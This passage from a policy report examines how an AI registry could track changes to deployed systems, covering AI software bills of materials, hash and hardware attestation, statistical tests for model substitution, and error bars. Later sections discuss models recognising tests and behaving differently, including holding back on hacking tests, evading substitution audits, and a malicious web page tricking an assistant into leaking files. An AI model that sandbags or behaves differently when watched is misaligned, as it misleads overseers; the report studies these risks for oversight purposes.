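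The performance figures in the last cluster concern security and reliability, so a company could report that its assistant is available 99.9% of the time and answers in six seconds without saying whether it can write working malware. Capability appears by name only in the model description, a free-text field for the model's capabilities, known limitations and lineage (the models it came from). An entry as brief as "good at coding" would arguably meet the capability part of that field. The field for external references can link to a model card with full test results, but nothing requires the card to contain any.

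The working group considered adding a field for how much a system can decide or do without a person. It recognised that this autonomy affects how much damage an attacker could do through a compromised system, but left the field out, noting that countries may address autonomy through safety requirements instead.

Even supporters of AI SBOMs have criticised the list, including Friedman, who led the US government's work on SBOMs for years. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that elements the G7 calls "not mandatory" can't serve as a minimum, and that fields such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. One company might write "input filter" while another lists twenty measures with their settings, and software couldn't usefully compare the two.

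### A sample entry

Suppose that the maker of the office assistant doesn't have its own language model and pays another company, Larch AI, for access to one over the internet. The maker also runs a small filter model on its own servers to catch harmful requests. A shortened AI SBOM, with invented names, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System name and version | OfficeHelp 4.2 |
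| System timestamp | 3 November 2026 |
| Model 1: name and producer | Larch-2, Larch AI |
| Model 1: identifier and version | "larch-2-latest"; version unknown |
| Model 1: hash | Unknown |
| Model 1: training datasets | Unknown |
| Model 2: name and version | OfficeHelp request filter 1.3 |
| Model 2: hash | SHA-256, 7c1e…04b9 |
| Model 2: training dataset | Office Requests, September 2026; 40,000 labelled requests written by staff; hash a95d…1f30 |
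| Tools | Document search, calendar |
| Data flow | User to filter to Larch AI's servers and back |
| Security metric | Filter blocks 96% of a set of known attacks |
| Operating figures | 99.9% uptime; median response time six seconds |

The entry is detailed about the small filter but nearly empty about the large model that OfficeHelp mainly relies on. The G7 guidance allows this, because an author who can't access a model's files should mark the hash as unknown. Larch AI knows the hash and the training data, but a regulator can't tell that from the entry, because "unknown" means only that OfficeHelp's maker doesn't know.

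Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models. They still want the standard to include these fields, with any gaps marked, partly because visible gaps put some pressure on suppliers.

### Which changes would the entry reveal?

| Change after release | Effect on the entry |
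|---|---|
| The maker replaces Larch-2 with a rival's model | New model name, producer and identifier |
| The maker retrains its filter on new data | New model version and hash; new dataset name and hash |
| The maker adds web browsing and code execution | New tools, and a new connection under data flow |
| The maker rewrites its scaffold | New version of that software component |
| The maker lets the calendar tool send invitations as well as read them | Probably none beyond a new system version |
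| The maker loosens the filter's threshold | Possibly a different security metric |
| The maker edits the system prompt | Probably none |
| The maker raises the inference budget | Possibly a longer response time |
| Larch AI puts a new model behind "larch-2-latest" | None until the maker finds out |

The entry shows replaced models and new datasets most reliably, because each has its own name, identifier and hash fields. It is less certain to show new tools. The G7 guidance mentions "tools used by the AI system" only as an illustrative example under infrastructure software. The main definition covers software "specifically required to deliver and run" the system, so a maker could argue that an optional web browser isn't required. Web browsing should still appear under data flow, where the examples include the interfaces of external services and "web grounding", meaning answers that draw on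 web searches.

Neither document has a field for the system prompt or the inference budget. A careful author could include the system prompt under CISA's provision for security-relevant configuration files, but that is optional. Someone could stretch the G7's "hyper-parameters of the model" to include a token limit, but the examples beside it concern a model's size and architecture. If the maker raised the limit enough for the assistant to finish much longer hacking tasks, as models did in AISI's tests, the only clue in the entry might be a slower response.

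The change to the model behind "larch-2-latest" is the hardest to detect. OfficeHelp's maker hasn't produced a new build, so nothing prompts it to write a new SBOM. The component's name stays the same, and its version and hash remain unknown. If Larch AI announces the change, the maker has new information about the component and should revise the entry. If Larch AI moved its alias as often as DeepSeek has moved "deepseek-chat", the entry could go out of date repeatedly without being edited. Even if Larch AI supplied a hash, a customer would still need a way to prove that the model answering its requests was the one listed in the SBOM.

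A more demanding list could catch some of these changes. In June 2026, a member of the House of Representatives proposed barring the US Department of Defense from AI contracts unless the contractor provides a "functional bill of materials" (Bynum, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The list would include safety filter settings, tool settings, whether each AI agent can read, write or execute, and a history of who changed each component, when and why. Contractors would have to deliver an updated list within 48 hours of a request. This would reveal the calendar tool's new permission and the looser filter. The proposal doesn't name the system prompt or the inference budget either, though its reference to the "configurations deployed in production" might cover both.

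### Where the law requires an SBOM

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose test for a substantial modification resembles the AI Act's, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The requirement is due to apply from 11 December 2027. The SBOM only has to cover the top-level components, so a manufacturer could comply without meeting the 2026 minimum elements. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, but market surveillance authorities can request it. An AI service that people use only through a website generally falls outside the Act, so a company might need an SBOM for an assistant it sells as installed software but not for the same assistant online.

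The AI Act doesn't mention SBOMs, but the technical documentation it requires for high-risk systems covers some of the same information, including software components, training data and testing procedures.

US law requires an SBOM for some medical devices. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), companies applying to market a "cyber device" have had to give the FDA an SBOM of the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components since March 2023. The FDA can refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is deficient. Because the requirement applies to applications, retraining an AI X-ray reader under an authorised change plan wouldn't by itself give the FDA a new SBOM.

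US federal purchasing rules on SBOMs have loosened. An executive order of May 2021 led to the first minimum elements for an SBOM, and later memoranda told agencies to obtain security attestations from software suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs. On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew those memoranda. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, wrote that the earlier policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". The 2021 order remains in force, and agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but each agency can now choose whether its contracts require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request. If an agency requires one for a cloud platform, the SBOM should describe the running production environment, which is more useful for AI than a list made before release.

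Some companies object that SBOMs reveal sensitive information. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles would have required manufacturers and importers to file an SBOM or a hardware list every year. After comments about confidentiality, the department dropped this requirement from the final rule, which took effect in March 2025. According to Morgan Lewis, companies must instead certify that they have checked their supply chains and keep supporting documents, which may include an SBOM, in case the department asks for them. This keeps the details out of a central file, but the department can't immediately search every company's components when a new threat appears.

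### How accurate are the lists?

Companies usually generate SBOMs with software that scans a program's files for known components. Two tools can produce different lists for the same program, in which case at least one list must be wrong. If one tool lists 120 components, another lists 150, and 100 appear on both lists, the tools agree on only 59% of the 170 distinct components.

CISA recognises that a poor choice of tool can cause errors. A tool might leave out a component, and an attacker might exploit differences in how tools read files to hide a malicious component. An omission is worse than a false match for a hospital searching for Log4j, because the hospital would check a false match but have no reason to check a product missing from the results.

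CISA says data quality has improved enough since 2021 that recipients can now expect accurate SBOMs, but it gives no figures. It also suggests using other tools to look for components that an SBOM omits, so it doesn't expect customers to rely on the list alone. The new signature field is of limited help because a valid signature shows who signed the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the list was accurate when it was signed.

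Names also cause errors, because different AI models can share a name and one model can go by several, as Friedman and Leiserson warn. If one company lists "Larch-2", another "Larch 2 Pro" and a third "larch-2-latest" for the same model, a regulator who searches for the first name may miss the other two. A hash of the model's files would identify it under any name, but only companies that have those files can compute one.

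There is much less experience with SBOMs for AI. Both main SBOM formats can now describe models and datasets, and several companies and at least two open-source projects offer tools for making AI SBOMs. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to use AI SBOMs internally, but they still call practical use "nascent". There seems to be no reliable count of the developers that produce AI SBOMs, and no large study of how accurate the SBOMs are. Such a study would be difficult because nobody outside Larch AI can check an SBOM against its model, the way an outsider can check an open-source program's SBOM against its code.

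Friedman and Leiserson don't think governments should require AI SBOMs immediately. Their model legislation gives officials 540 days to define the minimum contents and another 180 days to update the contracting rules, about two years in all. Until then, they would require suppliers to know what is in their AI systems and to answer questions about it, without prescribing a format. A regulator could use this rule sooner than an SBOM requirement, but would mostly have to trust what suppliers say about their own records.

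### A list of parts is not a measure of capability

An SBOM works well for security flaws because a flaw is usually in a particular component. Any program with the affected version of Log4j might have the Log4j flaw. A system's capabilities depend much more on how its components work together. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly twice as well at fixing software bugs in the best scaffold as in the worst. An SBOM would have named each scaffold but would not have shown this difference in performance.

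Parts that are harmless separately can also be risky together. The office assistant can't leak confidential files if it has no internet access, and it has nothing confidential to leak if it can't read them. If it can both read the files and browse the web, a malicious web page might trick it into sending the files to an attacker. The bill of materials would list both tools, but someone would have to think about the combination or test it to find the risk.

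Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AI SBOM "cannot fully capture the state or behavior" of an AI system at a given moment. They note that agents may start up for one task, use outside tools with a person's authority, and disappear when they finish.

A duty to report changes in behaviour can cover some of what a parts list misses. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes a contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government. Under the clause, in effect since 19 October 2026, a contractor has seven days to tell the government about any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes performance or truthfulness worse. A contractor would therefore have to report a new system prompt that made an assistant ignore its safety rules, even though the prompt might not appear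 in an SBOM. But the clause covers only changes for the worse, so a contractor wouldn't have to report that a model had become much better at breaking into networks if its safeguards were no weaker.

Supporters of AI SBOMs reply that the lists can show when someone should measure a system's capability again, even if they don't measure it themselves. A registry's software could compare each new SBOM with the last one and flag the system for a quick test whenever a model, tool or dataset changes. In this report's opening case, the release of the assistant's new web browser and code tool would have triggered a test, provided that the developer listed them. The regulator wouldn't need to predict how the tools would affect the scores.

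The lists can also show which other systems share a part. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a company that discovers a compromised model or a tainted dataset and needs to find every product that uses it. A regulator could run the same kind of search after a new capability is discovered in a model. Suppose testers find that Larch-2 can break into small networks if it can run code. A regulator with SBOMs for 3,000 registered systems might find that 140 use Larch-2 and that 35 of those also have a tool for running code. It could then ask for those 35 to be tested first. Without the lists, it would have to write to the makers of all 3,000. None of the current filings from the EU, California, New York or China would let a regulator run that search across all registered systems.

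A regulator that uses SBOMs to decide when to retest a system could receive too many of them. A company that releases 20 builds every working day would produce about 5,000 SBOMs a year, most of them recording small fixes to ordinary code. CISA warns that SBOMs for fast-changing cloud services may overwhelm the companies that send and receive them, and suggests letting customers' software fetch a snapshot when needed. An AI regulator could also ask for alerts only when certain fields change, such as the model's identifier or the list of tools.

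An unchanged SBOM is much weaker evidence. OfficeHelp's maker could rewrite the system prompt and raise the inference budget in the same month that Larch AI replaced the model, and the SBOM might stay the same. If the regulator therefore skipped the next scheduled test, the SBOM would have made the capability record less accurate.

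## How can a regulator check that an entry matches the running system?

The records described so far depend mostly on what companies report. To check an entry independently, a regulator must find out whether a service is running the registered version and whether it still performs as recorded. The two answers can differ. OfficeHelp could run the registered model but become much better at research after its maker added a browser. Or Larch AI could compress its model's weights to save money, creating a new version with almost the same test scores.

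### Checking the version with a hash

A regulator with a copy of the weights can easily check the version by calculating the file's hash and comparing it with the hash in the registry. Anyone can do the same for an open-weight model they have downloaded.

A regulator can't rely on a hash to check a model that runs on a company's own servers. An inspector can read a car's software identification number (RXSWIN) through the diagnostic port, but a customer of an online AI service only sends text and gets text back. The company could supply the registered file's hash while using a different model to answer requests, because a hash identifies a file but doesn't show which file produced an answer. An inspector could visit the data centre and hash the files there, but the company could replace them the next day.

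### Attested hardware

Some chips can link the answer to the file through a process called attestation. These chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area whose contents even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When software loads into this area, the chip hashes it and signs the result with a key that nobody should be able to extract. Someone else can then check the signature remotely.

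Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use attestation to connect a test score to the model that customers later use:

1. The auditor loads encrypted test questions and scoring software into the sealed area, and the developer loads the encrypted weights.
2. The software inside hashes everything and runs the test. The chip signs a statement linking the hashes to the score, which goes into a public log.
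3. When the developer later loads a model to serve customers, the software compares its hash with the log and stops if they differ.
4. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and its score.

The team's prototype, which used a small Llama model, cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the same model on an ordinary graphics chip. Most of the difference arose because the prototype ran on general-purpose processors, which are slow at this work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tested a similar model on an Nvidia graphics chip with its own sealed area. When the chip handled 64 requests at once, the protection reduced its output by less than 3%.

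Large models need many chips working together, and the sealed areas available in 2025 didn't support this well. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), current Nvidia systems also encrypt the links between chips and let a remote user verify the whole arrangement.

Security is a harder problem than speed. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack that defeated the latest protections from three chipmakers. The attacker must compromise the operating system and put a small device between a memory chip and its socket. Installing the device requires physical access to the machine, but an AI company that wants to deceive a regulator may well own it.

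*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore rates attestation on AI chips as still needing research, which means governments could rely on it in roughly five to ten years. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed twenty ways of governing AI models in use, including attestation, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Attestation is more convincing when it comes from an ordinary company that would lose customers and face fines if caught tampering with its servers.

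Even secure attestation covers only what the chip measures. If the hashed files don't include the system prompt and tool settings, OfficeHelp's maker could change both and the signature would still be valid.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

An outsider can compare a service's answers with those of the model it claims to run, even without the company's cooperation. Checking for identical answers doesn't work, however. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to the same models running on their own machines, with every model set to choose the most likely word each time. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

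Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. They asked a service to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each, and had a reference copy of the model do the same. They then calculated

D = S(R, R) + S(A, A) − 2 × S(R, A)

where R is the set of reference answers, A is the set from the service, and S is the average share of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. Suppose two reference answers match at 6% of positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only 4.5%. Then D is 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.09 = 0.03. If both sets came from the same model, D would be close to zero. To find out how far from zero chance alone could push it, the team repeated the calculation many times with two sets of answers from the reference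 model.

In summer 2024, a research team tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which a provider offers a particular model, from nine companies serving Meta's Llama models. Eleven (35%) differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. To be fair to the companies, the team flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision model and a common, slightly less precise version. Liang, a member of the team, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team's paper discloses this and states that the team shared nothing with the companies before publication.

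A flagged endpoint doesn't necessarily perform worse. On a coding test, larger values of D went with larger differences in accuracy, but the relationship was moderate. A flag also doesn't show whether a company compressed the weights, fine-tuned the model or made a mistake in its software. For one of Perplexity's endpoints, D was 0.03, about the same as between that Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

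#### Partial substitution

A company could cheat by replacing the model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed model into those from the original. When 20% came from the compressed model, Gao's test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag an honest service. A company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model.

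Substitutions are harder to detect because honest companies also choose different settings. One may make answers more varied by default, and another may add its own system prompt. A tester who allows for these differences can miss small substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that, after such an allowance, Gao's test and a later one caught none of the services that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with another model.

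*API-TAIL* describes a more sensitive method. It first adjusts for anything that makes all the answers more or less predictable, such as a setting that controls how varied they are. It then counts the answers that the claimed model would still have been very unlikely to write. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. It flagged any given honest endpoint in at most 6.9% of audits.

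When the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the method never caught 10% substitution and caught 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This failure matters a great deal for a registry because a developer that quietly sends some customers to last month's version is at least as plausible as one that uses a competitor's model.

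The tester also needs the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT models. For these, a regulator could collect answers on the day of registration and compare later answers with them. That would show later changes but not whether the company was running the registered model on the first day.

### Watching for changes

Comparing a service with its own past behavior can be very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent a model the letter "x" and asked for a single token in reply. Their method uses the probabilities that some services return for the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, but a lasting shift in their averages means that something has changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect even a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a GPT-4.1 endpoint every hour would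 cost about $0.14 a year.

The team watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had no independent record of what the providers had done, so some of the suspected changes may have been false alarms. When they asked, Lambda and Nebius AI wouldn't share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

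Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach return these probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a way to detect changes without them. It uses prompts for which a model is almost evenly split between two words to begin its answer. If the model says "yes" about half the time and "no" the other half, a tiny change in the weights can make it say "yes" every time. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. In one case, Together AI confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year.

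Neither method shows what has changed or whether the change matters. A new graphics chip can trigger an alert, as can a new model. Both methods would miss a new browser tool if OfficeHelp's maker added it without affecting the reply to the test prompt. But at these prices, a regulator could monitor thousands of services and investigate only those that trigger an alert.

The regulator would also have to decide which services to watch. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models. Of the 24 endpoints they examined, 11 failed a check of the model's identity, though such checks give probable rather than certain identification. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers they tested. An accurate entry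 for Gemini could therefore tell a reseller's customers very little about the model they are using.

### Has the score really changed?

Once a regulator suspects a change, it has to repeat the original tests. Suppose OfficeHelp's entry lists a 60% completion rate on a set of office tasks. A regulator tests the system on 200 new tasks of the same kind, and it completes 66% of them. The system may have improved, or the new tasks may happen to be easier.

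The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance. For the difference between two independent runs, each with n tasks and a true success rate of p, it is

√(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 200, the standard error of the difference between two runs is √(0.48 / 200), or about 4.9 percentage points. About 95% of the time, two runs of an unchanged system will differ by no more than 1.96 standard errors, or 9.6 points. A change of less than roughly 10 points may therefore be noise, so the regulator can't conclude much from a six-point rise.

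#### Running the same tasks on both versions

The comparison becomes much more precise if both versions attempt the same tasks, because neither can get an easier set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired approach wherever it is practicable. The standard error then depends on the tasks where the versions disagree:

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Here b is the share of tasks that only the new version completes, and c is the share that only the old one does. Suppose the old version completes 120 of the 200 tasks and the new one completes 132. The new version completes 20 tasks that the old one failed, but fails eight that the old one completed. Then b is 0.10, c is 0.04, and the standard error is about 2.6 points. The 95% margin is now 5.1 points, so the same six-point rise is probably real.

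To make this comparison later, the regulator needs the old result for every task, not just an overall score such as 60%. A list of which tasks the system passed would be enough, even if the company had since switched the old version off. Averaging the results of several attempts at each task also helps, since a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Adding tasks also reduces the error, but slowly. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves it, so 800 tasks in each of two independent runs would bring the margin down to 4.8 points. A margin of two points would require about 4,600 tasks in each run.

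#### Errors in the error bars

These formulas assume that each task is independent. If the 200 tasks are 40 questions, each in five slightly different wordings, a model that fails one wording will probably fail the others. In the worst case, the test is only as precise as one with 40 tasks, and the standard error for two independent runs is 11 points instead of 4.9. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of two points should be between 3.3 and 5.

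A regulator should also expect false alarms. If it tests 20 unchanged products with a 95% margin, on average one will appear to have changed. It can repeat the test on that product with new tasks before accusing anyone of filing an outdated entry.

Finding no significant change does not prove that an entry is still right. If two independent runs of 200 tasks both give 60%, the true difference could still be nine points in either direction. To confirm an entry, the regulator should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, say five points, and then run enough tasks to rule out a change of that size.

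### The Volkswagen case

Better statistics can't help if a product behaves differently during tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of three diesel cars, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation. The two Volkswagens met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. When the researchers drove them on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the boot, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

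Volkswagen's software detected when a car was probably being tested in a laboratory, using signs such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. It turned the emission controls up for the test and down on the road. When regulators in California and at the US Environmental Protection Agency asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software fix. California's regulator tested the repaired cars, found that they still emitted too much, and kept asking. In September 2015, with approval of its 2016 models at stake, Volkswagen admitted to using the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

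Repeating the approval test would not have exposed this, because the cars would have passed every time. The researchers found it by measuring cars in normal use, which the software didn't recognise as a test.

The EU was already working on road tests when the scandal broke. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test. At first, they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. From 2019, stronger rules required authorities as well as manufacturers to test cars already in use, including on the road. These checks cover cars up to five years old or driven up to 100,000 kilometres.

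Since September 2020, each EU country has also had to carry out at least one market surveillance test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there in the previous year. A country that registered two million vehicles must do at least 50 tests. The European Commission can also test vehicles itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules. These powers make enforcement less dependent on the authority that approved the car, which may be reluctant to look for its own mistakes.

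### AI models that recognise tests

An AI company could copy Volkswagen's method by sending test questions it recognizes to a better or safer model. A model can also learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Test prompts often have tidy instructions, invented companies and implausibly easy opportunities to misbehave.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. For all six, a simple classifier could separate the two using the model's internal activity, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models represent the difference but not that they act on it, since a model could process the two kinds of prompt differently and still answer both as well as it can.

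If a model does act on the difference, the recorded score could be too high or too low. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), written partly by UK government researchers, notes that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. So OfficeHelp might refuse 98% of harmful requests in a test and a smaller share in real use. A model could also hold back on a test of hacking skill, which would make its entry understate the danger.

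Running more tasks doesn't correct this kind of error. With 5,000 tasks instead of 200, the regulator would get a very precise measurement of how the model behaves when it recognises a test. A high capability score is somewhat more reliable than a propensity score, because a model can't easily fake the solution to a hard problem. A low capability score is weaker evidence, since it could mean that the model can't do the task or that it didn't try.

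Testers can make tests look more like real use, for instance by building them from actual customer requests with personal details removed. They can also look for mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also compare test results with records of ordinary use. If OfficeHelp almost never sends files to strangers in tests but does so every week for customers, the regulator should trust the records of ordinary use.

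### Who would do the checking?

#### Outside evaluators

Measure 3.5 of the EU code requires developers of models with systemic risk to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access after release. Evaluators get the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk they are evaluating, along with its written reasoning if available. They also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what a user could do after getting past the safeguards. The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models also applies here, separately for each risk.

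The measure, as Samwald and colleagues wrote it, also protects the evaluators. Developers can't take legal or technical action against them over their tests or findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. A developer can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

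But the developer selects the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, and the code doesn't specify how many are adequate. The developer also supplies the access, so an evaluator can't be sure that it is testing the model customers use. To check, the evaluator could open an ordinary customer account without telling the developer, send the same prompts through that account and the supplied access, and apply a test like Gao's. It would have to use the same system prompt and settings for both, because otherwise the test might only detect differences in those.

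#### The AI Office and national authorities

Since August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It can do this to judge compliance when the information a company has provided isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A company that refuses access can be fined as much as for other breaches of the rules on general-purpose models.

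The power to demand access is stronger than anything the code gives evaluators, but it doesn't allow routine inspections. The Office needs one of the two grounds before it starts, whereas a vehicle authority can pick a car at random. An inexpensive public check that shows an unexplained change could help provide those grounds.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act gives national authorities access to documentation and data. They can also demand source code if other checks have proved insufficient and they need it to assess compliance.

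Government institutes such as the UK's AISI have staff who can run difficult tests, as AISI's work on inference budgets showed. They can also handle dangerous subjects that a university might not be allowed to study. But AISI generally relies on developers' agreement for special access, so a developer can refuse to help with a test it doesn't want. An institute that works closely with developers may also hesitate to embarrass them in public.

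#### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incidents can reveal abilities that nobody thought to test. If OfficeHelp breaks into a supplier's network while trying to finish an order, the regulator learns that it can do so, even if its entry doesn't list that ability. The code suggests that developers also collect user feedback, offer anonymous reporting channels and pay people who find faults. These reports can't confirm that an entry is accurate, since many failures go unnoticed and a popular product will attract more complaints than an obscure one with the same faults.

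Employees may be the only people who know that a company gave evaluators a different version or left out a worrying score. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. California's frontier model law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The California law may not protect an engineer who knows only that a registry score is out of date, because it covers reports of violations of the act and of specific, substantial dangers from catastrophic risk.

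### Objections to outside checks

Detecting a change costs cents, but finding out how it affected a model's abilities can be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A serious test of an agent costs far more. If each of 200 tasks uses 50 million tokens (the larger budget in AISI's computer security tests) and a million tokens cost $3, one run costs $30,000. A regulator could afford that after an alarm or an incident, but not every week for every product.

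**Confidentiality.** Developers don't want to hand over their weights, and testers don't want developers to see their questions, which could end up in training data. The code forbids developers from training on evaluators' tests without permission, but an evaluator can't easily check that they comply. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a trusted execution environment could protect both sides, because the regulator wouldn't see the model and the operator wouldn't see the test. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware so that nobody has to rely on one maker, but a flaw in any maker's hardware could then leak both the weights and the questions.

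Companies can make outside checks harder without refusing them. During the study by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. The team's one-token test no longer worked there, although it still worked through OpenAI's own interface. OpenAI may have had an ordinary technical reason for the change. A regulator that relies on such a test would need the right to keep running it. That right would have to cover ordinary customer accounts as well as special access, because otherwise a company could keep the registered version just for inspectors.

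## Which practices fit an AI registry, and where do they fail?

Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and software all need to know what has changed in a product and whether the old evidence still applies. Their methods would catch different changes to an AI system, and the differences are easiest to see by applying each method to the same product.

### One assistant, five changes

The following example of a year in a registry is invented. OfficeHelp, the office assistant built on another company's model, enters the registry on 1 January 2027. It completes 60% of a set of office tasks and 20% of a set of hacking exercises, and its filter blocks 96% of a set of known attacks. The approval file records the whole deployed configuration: model version, system prompt, tools, inference budget and filter setting.

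The maker also has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that allows new wording in the system prompt, retraining on office documents, changes to the filter setting, and up to three times the original inference budget. After each change, OfficeHelp must still complete at least 57% of the office tasks and no more than 25% of the hacking exercises, and the filter must block at least 94% of the attacks.

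In February the maker rewords the system prompt to get shorter answers. Under the plan, it reruns the tests, finds all three scores within the limits and releases the new prompt the same day. Under the type-approval rules, it must tell the authority, because the file contains the old wording. The authority could just replace the page if the old results still covered the product, but nobody can tell whether they do by reading the prompt. The authority would probably want a quick rerun of the tests, which would make the change an extension.

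In April the maker adds web browsing and code execution, and the score on the hacking exercises rises to 38%. The plan doesn't mention new tools, so the maker has to apply again. The type-approval rules also lead to new tests, because the update adds functions that the product lacked at approval. The software bill of materials (SBOM) lists both tools and the new connection to the web, but it has no field for the score. Suppose the authority accepts the new score and raises the plan's limit for hacking to 43%.

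In June the maker pays for fine-tuning on office documents, using 2% of the model's original training compute. Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) work best for this kind of change, because the maker can describe the data and tests beforehand. The compute used is far below the EU's one-third threshold, so the change would probably give nobody new duties under the present rules.

In September the maker raises the inference budget tenfold, exceeding the plan's threefold limit. In November it loosens the filter after complaints about blocked requests, and the share of attacks blocked falls to 91%.

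| Change | PCCP | Type-approval rules | SBOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded system prompt | Maker tests and releases it | Revision, or extension if the authority wants new tests | New system version only |
| Web browsing and code execution | New application | Extension or new approval, with new tests and a new identifier | Shows the tools and the web connection |
| Fine-tuning with 2% of original compute | Maker tests and releases it if it passes | Extension if the old tests no longer cover the model | Shows a new model version and dataset, if the supplier shares them |
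| Tenfold inference budget | New application, because the plan stops at threefold | Extension, because a changed setting counts as an update | Possibly a longer response time |
| Loosened filter | Maker can't release it, because 91% is below the limit | Extension if the authority accepts the lower figure | Possibly a different security metric |

The type-approval rules catch all five changes, but mainly because the invented file lists every setting. If the file had given only the model's name, the maker could have changed the prompt, budget and filter without altering any recorded detail. The rules are also slow, since up to five changes in a year would go to an official for a decision. The PCCP sends two changes to the authority, blocks one and leaves two to the maker, whose test results the authority may not see until it asks for them. The SBOM requires the least work but involves no measurement.

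### What each practice needs in order to work

Fixed review dates require only a schedule and a person responsible for the entry, so an AI registry can adopt them unchanged. They suit AI products better than they suit cars, because an AI product's abilities can change even when nobody has updated the product.

An AI registry can also adopt certification of the maker's update process unchanged. An auditor needs a complete log of past updates and the right to pick some and check how the maker classified them, but doesn't have to predict what an update will do. If a maker wrongly treated 10% of its updates as minor, an auditor who checked 30 updates at random would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one of the misclassified ones. Vehicle rules already require such a certificate, although its effectiveness is largely unproven.

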